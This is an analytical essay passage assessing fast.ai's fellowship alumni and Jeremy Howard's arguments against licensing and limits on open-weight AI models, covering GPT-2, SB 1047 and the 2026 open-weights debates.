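fast.ai often listed what its students were doing, and some items on the list began as plans. In February 2017 Thomas introduced Sahil Singla, who worked at an Indian start-up that used satellite images to help the government find villages with crop failure or landlessness. He planned to build better insurance and lending models for farmers, who often had to borrow from predatory lenders. By August, Thomas was writing that students and teachers were already using deep learning to provide better crop insurance in India. fast.ai repeated this into 2019 without naming an insurer or saying how many farmers had benefited. Singla may well have built something in the meantime, but the public claim changed faster than the public evidence.

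Most of the malaria project owed little to the course. Karthik Mahadevan was an industrial designer in the Netherlands. His university, TU Delft, traces the idea to a medical hackathon in Uganda. He and other designers produced the Excelscope, a low-cost device that uses a smartphone to photograph a magnified blood smear. Software then marks possible parasites for a laboratory technician to check. The Index Project's *Excelscope* (2017) lists him as one of five designers, and he had worked on the device before Thomas announced his fellowship.

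A new student team took over the Excelscope and won the Dutch round of the James Dyson Award in 2018. They wrote in their entry that the software for detecting parasites and focusing the image still had to be adapted for Android phones. Sending the pictures to a server instead might not work, because many of the places that needed the device had no reliable connection. A research consortium continued developing it, but the 2018 version was a prototype, and nothing suggests that clinics in Uganda relied on it.

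Mahadevan's next project did reach users. After he gave a talk at a school for the blind in India, the students told him they wanted independence, particularly access to visual information. He and Karthik Kannan, another fellow from the same round, founded Envision, whose app describes photographs and reads text aloud. Kannan had applied to fast.ai with a similar idea, a wearable camera to help blind people find their way indoors, and he later said fast.ai had sown the seed of the company.

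Envision was still small when Delta reported, in *Envision brings the visual world to life for blind people*, that it had six employees and €50,000 of revenue so far that year. Combs (2024) reported in *Google Glass lives on through award-winning app Envision* that by 2024 the company was also selling smart glasses that ran its software on Google's discontinued Glass hardware. Kannan was still its technology chief in April 2025, when AXSChat (2025) interviewed him.

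This is the best case for the fellowships, but it does not quite fit the premise that domain experts should build the models themselves. Neither founder was blind. Mahadevan had trained to design for people who can see, and he told Delta that even a blindfold did not help much, because a designer who hears the word "button" still pictures one. Envision therefore brought visually impaired people, whom he called "the experts", into its development to work with the people training the models.

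Dawit Haile had studied computer science in Eritrea without an internet connection, worked for the education department there, and then become an engineer in Lithuania. By January 2018 he was a data scientist in the San Francisco area and, Thomas reported, credited fast.ai for the job. In his spare time he was building a translator between English and his native Tigrinya, a language the big companies had neglected. He does not seem to have published it, but people outside the fast.ai fellowships also built Tigrinya translators. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, who has a doctorate in applied machine learning, built one at his company Lesan, according to DAIR's *Asmelash Teka Hadgu*. Q42's *Hacking Tigrinya* reports that a Dutch non-profit venture made another for Eritrean refugees when Google Translate did not cover the language.

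Tahsin Mayeesha was a student in Bangladesh who had already analysed newspaper coverage of violence against women and was finishing an online machine learning qualification despite power cuts and a broken generator. She hoped to translate Japanese comics into English. In 2019, according to her DeepAI profile, she built a prototype that packaged ULMFiT, Howard and Ruder's method, for Google's TensorFlow software. She then worked on Bengali, which has about 300 million speakers but had no large dataset for training systems to answer questions. She explains on her website that she and two colleagues trained a system on a translated English dataset, tested it on questions about Bangladeshi culture, and compared its answers with children's. Her University of North Texas page lists her as a doctoral student with papers on AI regulation in South Asia and on barriers to women in computing. She credits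 fast.ai on her website as one of several fellowships and scholarships.

The most prominent alumna is Sara Hooker. Thomas named her as a student in the first class, without saying whether she held a fellowship. She grew up in several African countries and studied economics. Datacast's *Economics, Data For Good and AI Research with Sara Hooker* adds that she had worked on spam detection and recommendations at Udemy, an online course company, and founded Delta Analytics, which lends data scientists to non-profits. So she was fairly new to coding but already familiar with machine learning.

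*Data Science for Good* (Hooker and McPherson, 2017) describes how Delta's volunteers worked with the charity Rainforest Connection on a model to detect illegal logging in sound recordings from old mobile phones in the forests of Peru, Ecuador and Brazil. It is not clear how many loggers the model helped catch. Hooker joined Google Brain's training programme for researchers. Some of her later work there fits Thomas's argument well, including a study of whether shrinking a model harms its accuracy more on some groups than on others.

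At the AI company Cohere, Sara Hooker championed Aya, a project in which 3,000 researchers from 119 countries improved AI for dozens of neglected languages. In *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, Kahn (2026) reported on her new company, Adaption Labs, which wants models to adapt to a task without retraining. If she succeeds, fewer people will need fine-tuning, which she learned from fast.ai.

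### What the stories can show

fast.ai has enough good examples of people without graduate mathematics doing useful work with deep learning to refute early critics who said they couldn't. These cases are much weaker evidence that the fellowships caused the success, because fast.ai picked capable people, often with a record of finishing projects, and then publicised the ones who did well. The fellows' choice of problems also proves little, since every applicant had to propose one and fast.ai could favour proposals it liked.

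fast.ai could have run a better test. In the autumn of 2017 it had more good applicants for diversity places than money, so it could have followed those who narrowly missed out as well as those who got in. Even this would have measured only the benefit of the live class, because both groups could take the free course online.

Several of the best-known alumni also left their original fields to work in AI, whereas the founders had hoped deep learning would become an ordinary tool in other professions. A doctoral student in astronomy came closer to that hope, writing in reply to Howard's 2019 invitation that the course and the fastai library had made it possible to publish a paper on the evolution of galaxies.

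Thomas said in the 2021 Scale Events conversation that the field was still "overly homogeneous". That year women received 21.3% of new AI doctorates in North America, and they later held under a third of AI-related jobs at American technology companies, according to figures in Time. These numbers are a few years old and measure different things from Thomas's 2016 figures, so they do not show a trend. They also leave out race and nationality, which mattered just as much to her argument. If she was right that companies were overlooking qualified people, training more of them could have only a limited effect, because the companies still decided whom to hire.

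## From wider access to opposing limits on open models

fast.ai's students could fine-tune a trained network because researchers usually published their weights. In February 2019 OpenAI broke with that custom. It announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, but released only a much smaller version. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI feared that people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

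### Undecided about GPT-2

Howard shared the worry, telling The Verge that such models could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that "would drown out all other speech". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* repeats this warning.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, guessed that another group could train its own copy of GPT-2 in a month on 80 processors for about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with failed attempts. He concluded that by withholding the model, OpenAI had gained at least a couple of months and shut out small organisations without that sort of money.

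Howard welcomed OpenAI's delay in releasing the model. People who find a flaw in software normally warn those affected before publishing it, and an attack that comes without warning is called a zero-day. Howard did not want zero-days to become normal in AI, but he disliked shutting out small organisations. He thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. Such a government could easily find $100,000, while its targets would lack the tools to detect the campaign and respond to it. He also thought large groups were better at creating than at destroying, as with Wikipedia. On whether OpenAI should release the model, he said, "Frankly, I don't know."

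Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate, soon made an open copy of GPT-2. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Johnny (2019) wrote "It's finally here!" in *OpenAI GPT-2 larger model released*, a post on fast.ai's forum that November.

### From both sides to one

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Howard spent two months asking 54 experts what was happening in AI and what to do about it. He then set out opposing cases in an unfinished draft, *What on earth is going on with AI?* One chapter consists of notes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They accept that some AI systems will misbehave, and want a variety of models so that no single one can do too much damage. They also suggest holding back a leading open model for about 90 days while researchers use it to find and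 report software flaws.

The next chapter argues the reverse, that society may need licences and audits to keep powerful models under central control. A company can screen users' prompts and a model's answers only while the model stays on machines the company controls, and anyone with the weights could run the model without that screening. In the draft, Howard himself advised against rushed decisions that would be hard to undo.

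Howard took a clearer side in May 2023, when leaders of AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that people misusing AI were a more immediate danger than AI acting on its own. They thought the greatest risks came from people who use technology to gather power, and that the signatories' proposals would entrench the signatories. But they also supported precaution, and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted god-like AI.

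### The argument against licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by a large group that included people connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models. An authority would enforce them, perhaps through licensing, which means that developers would need official permission to deploy such models and possibly to build them. Howard read the paper before its release, and one of its authors, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued as follows:

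1. A powerful language model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm.
2. A rule that demands such a guarantee keeps the weights inside the company. The public gets a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the weights can do far more than customers can. They can adapt the model, study it and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.
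4. Others who want that power will get it anyway. Training GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million, which very large companies and most governments could afford, and criminals can steal weights and copy them for nothing.
5. Most of the people who would have used the full model to protect society are stuck with the restricted service.
6. So large a gap in power may end in violence, or in the subjection of everyone without access.

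Howard meant this to apply if AI became extremely powerful. If progress stalled, he thought licensing's main harm would be protecting a few companies from competition. His title refers to the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote; a "Dislightenment" would reverse this by trusting only an elite.

Howard wanted governments to regulate how models are used. Anyone who did harm with a model would be liable, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass an audit first. Governments could also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He admitted this would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers.

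The weakest step is from the first to the second. Regulators rarely demand a guarantee of safety. They approve medicines that sometimes kill patients because the expected benefit is large enough. They could judge open models the same way. The fourth step is also hard to reconcile with the sixth. If weights leak to everyone, the gap in power shrinks, and if controls mostly work, few criminals get the weights. Howard's fear depends on controls stopping universities and hospitals but not gangs and governments. That could happen, since universities obey the law, but it is a guess about how well companies would guard their models.

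### What carried over from 2016

Much of the argument came from fast.ai's founding theory. Experts need a powerful model's weights to adapt it fully to their own problems. Howard had long feared that the rich would capture the technology first, and licensing looked to him like a way to make their advantage permanent. He also still distrusted gatekeepers, and in 2023 he cited research on "elite panic", the assumption among the powerful that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster.

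The case against limits depends heavily on two newer claims that the 2016 theory did not need. The first, which Howard initially made about GPT-2, is that many defenders will beat a few attackers. The 2016 theory did not need this claim because a model that detects tuberculosis, for example, is of little use to an attacker. The second is that controls cannot be enforced. Howard argued in 2023 that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a large model, as they had already done for medical research, so a limit on training would require surveillance of personal computers. Shavit had called such surveillance "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Someone could therefore agree with everything fast.ai taught and still want limits on the most capable models.

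### Release, deployment and SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of very large models. It passed the state Senate 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard wrote for himself, not for Answer.AI. He said that the developer of a model cannot prevent every misuse, any more than the developer of a word processor can. If developers were liable anyway, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded lawyers could afford to make such tools. He asked the state to regulate the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

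On 17 June, Howard (2024) made the argument more precise in *What policy makers need to know about AI* by distinguishing release from deployment. He defined release as giving the weights and code to someone else, and deployment as running a model as part of a system that affects something. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy their best models without releasing them, so a rule on release falls mainly on developers of open models. Howard argued that weights, which are a list of numbers, do no harm until someone deploys them. He claimed that the state could therefore leave release unregulated without any loss of safety.

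His example was Qwen 2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. After another group fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, its answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status. Wiener had proposed that the original developer stay responsible unless the fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original computation. Under that rule, Alibaba would have been responsible for behaviour it had trained its model to avoid.

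Howard also thought the bill would not achieve its aim. It defined an AI model as something that infers how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". He doubted that this covered a base model, which has only learned to predict missing words, but he thought widening the definition would block large open models entirely.

According to an update now at the top of the article, the Assembly's privacy committee had told Howard that the definition came from another bill, AB 2885, whose drafters had combined several existing definitions of AI systems. Two days later Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, treated this as confirmation that the bill should cover systems and not models. The definition's origin explains the odd wording, but it is weak evidence of what SB 1047's drafters wanted, because they had set a threshold based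 on the computing power used in training and had evidently meant to regulate models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2885 that September, Mondaq reports.

In the second post, Howard also makes his most important concession, that rules on deployed systems would prevent accidents by well-meaning people but "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". He wrote that releasing weights would give more "good guys" and more "bad guys" full use of the technology, and that choosing between control and access was a question of values. This contradicts his claim two days earlier that not restricting release would not affect safety. It is also a better account of the choice, although the choice depends partly on how much harm a bad actor could do, which evidence can help estimate.

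The final bill was narrower than Howard's criticism suggests. According to Brookings, it would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing over $500 million of damage. Howard's main objection, made to an earlier version, has less force here because reasonable care is not a guarantee. Hardly any of fast.ai's students could have trained a model that expensive, but they might still have lost out if Meta, say, had decided its next model was too legally risky to release. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Wisedocs' *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*.

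### The case for limits

*Frontier AI Regulation* started from the premise that new capabilities are hard to predict, so developers may not know what a model can do without intensive testing. In the passages Howard quotes, the paper warned that rules for particular sectors would probably miss some of the most severe risks. It advised against open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment would be safe.

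Howard advised against decisions that are hard to undo. He applied this to regulation, since companies that profit from a bad rule will fight to keep it. He has a point, but legislatures do sometimes repeal laws. A company that discovers a danger in its own service can also change the service or shut it down, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. His advice therefore seems to count at least as much against releasing a dangerous model.

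Biology is the hardest case for Howard's view that many defenders will outdo a few attackers. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that capable models might let attackers weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly, whereas a defence would take years. He gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccine development, as the best case for a defence. Millions of people with good models could help to design a vaccine, but someone would still have to test, manufacture and administer it.

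Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Amodei did not ask for a ban. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wanted safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made open models good. This criticism would be fair if open models failed the test simply because other people could alter them later, but less fair if the test measured how much a model, including likely altered versions, added to what an attacker could already do.

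Amodei was answering an open letter that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed in defence of open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Both sides had money at stake. The Next Web pointed out that the White House had accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of using Anthropic's Fable model to build its open model Kimi K3. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells chips to people who run open models.

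The case for open models is stronger in cybersecurity, since defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, some people wanted limits on open models, arguing that the world's software would not be ready for one as capable. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert (2026) answered that they were reducing many unknowns to one simple policy, which could leave defenders less prepared.

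Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes both dangers seriously. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with enough funding to compete with AI companies. This could let many more people study advanced models even if some were too dangerous to publish, though someone would still have to decide who could have access.

### Do people need the weights?

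fast.ai's plan always depended on somebody's weights, whether for the bird classifier in the first lesson or for ULMFiT, its method for text. For models like these, sharing knowledge without sharing weights would have been close to useless.

The most capable models are different because anyone who can run their weights gets their abilities, including people who would never have finished a course. A student who takes a course still has to do the work, and can then build only what the available data and machines allow. A radiologist can fine-tune a modest open model, which a limit starting at $100 million in training costs would not affect.

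Access to weights is also less useful to most people than it sounds, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users and freed developers instead. A nurse is unlikely to run a frontier model at home, though a local company might run one for her hospital. The comparison with open-source software is also imperfect because many open models come with only the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code.

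The best reason to want a model's weights is that someone can take a service away. Lambert and Xu (2026) recount in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals everywhere from Anthropic's most advanced models. fast.ai's first international fellow was a language researcher in Lahore. Someone in his position would have lost access to those models at once but kept any weights he had already downloaded. This is a good argument for capable open models, but they don't need to be the most capable in the world.

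### The evidence by 2026

Howard's 2023 prediction that people with access only to "narrow portals" would contribute little to society seems wrong, since hundreds of millions of people now use ChatGPT every week and many of them probably do something useful with it. But control is concentrated, as he feared. Three providers handle about 88% of American companies' production use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a company that builds open models.

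Open models have stayed fairly close behind the best models. Axios reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The companies with the best weights had therefore not yet gained a lead that others couldn't close, though they also didn't have the protection of a licensing regime of the kind Howard opposed. In 2024 he also warned that restrictions in California would leave Americans relying on Chinese open models. Newsom vetoed the bill, but all the key open models that Lambert lists for 2026 are Chinese.

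The evidence on whether controls can hold is mixed. If the White House is right about Kimi K3, a rival copied some of what Anthropic's model could do without stealing the weights. But volunteers with gaming computers have not become an important source of open models. Every release on Lambert's full list, which goes back to 2023, came from a company, such as Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A government would therefore have far fewer developers to watch than Howard supposed, although many of them are in China and beyond the reach of American law. The supply of open models also depends on a handful of companies continuing to give them away.

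More defenders do not necessarily make software safer. People with good models can most easily help by finding flaws, but maintainers still have to check each report and write a fix, and users have to install it. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, the 90 days that Narayanan and Kapoor suggested would not be enough, unless AI also speeds up the fixes.

Even a short lead for closed models gives defenders some of the extra time that Howard welcomed in 2019. Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar point in *AI #197* in December, after the US government and several large AI and technology companies urged a rapid switch to new forms of encryption. He warned that AI would gain abilities nobody had planned for, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead.

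Howard's latest stated view is from June 2026, before Kimi K3 and the warnings about encryption. Willison (2026) quotes a thread in which Howard discussed recursive self-improvement, where AI helps to build better AI. He did not want to slow it down: "I think we should open it up and democratize it as much as possible." If others wanted to slow it, he said, the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to the model. He thought Anthropic was doing the opposite, which would widen the imbalance of power.

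The frontier could still advance under this proposal, although Howard said that "by definition" it would not. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the laboratory it overtook could then do the same. The proposal would spread power among the leading laboratories, which he has wanted since 2016, and it might well speed up the research.
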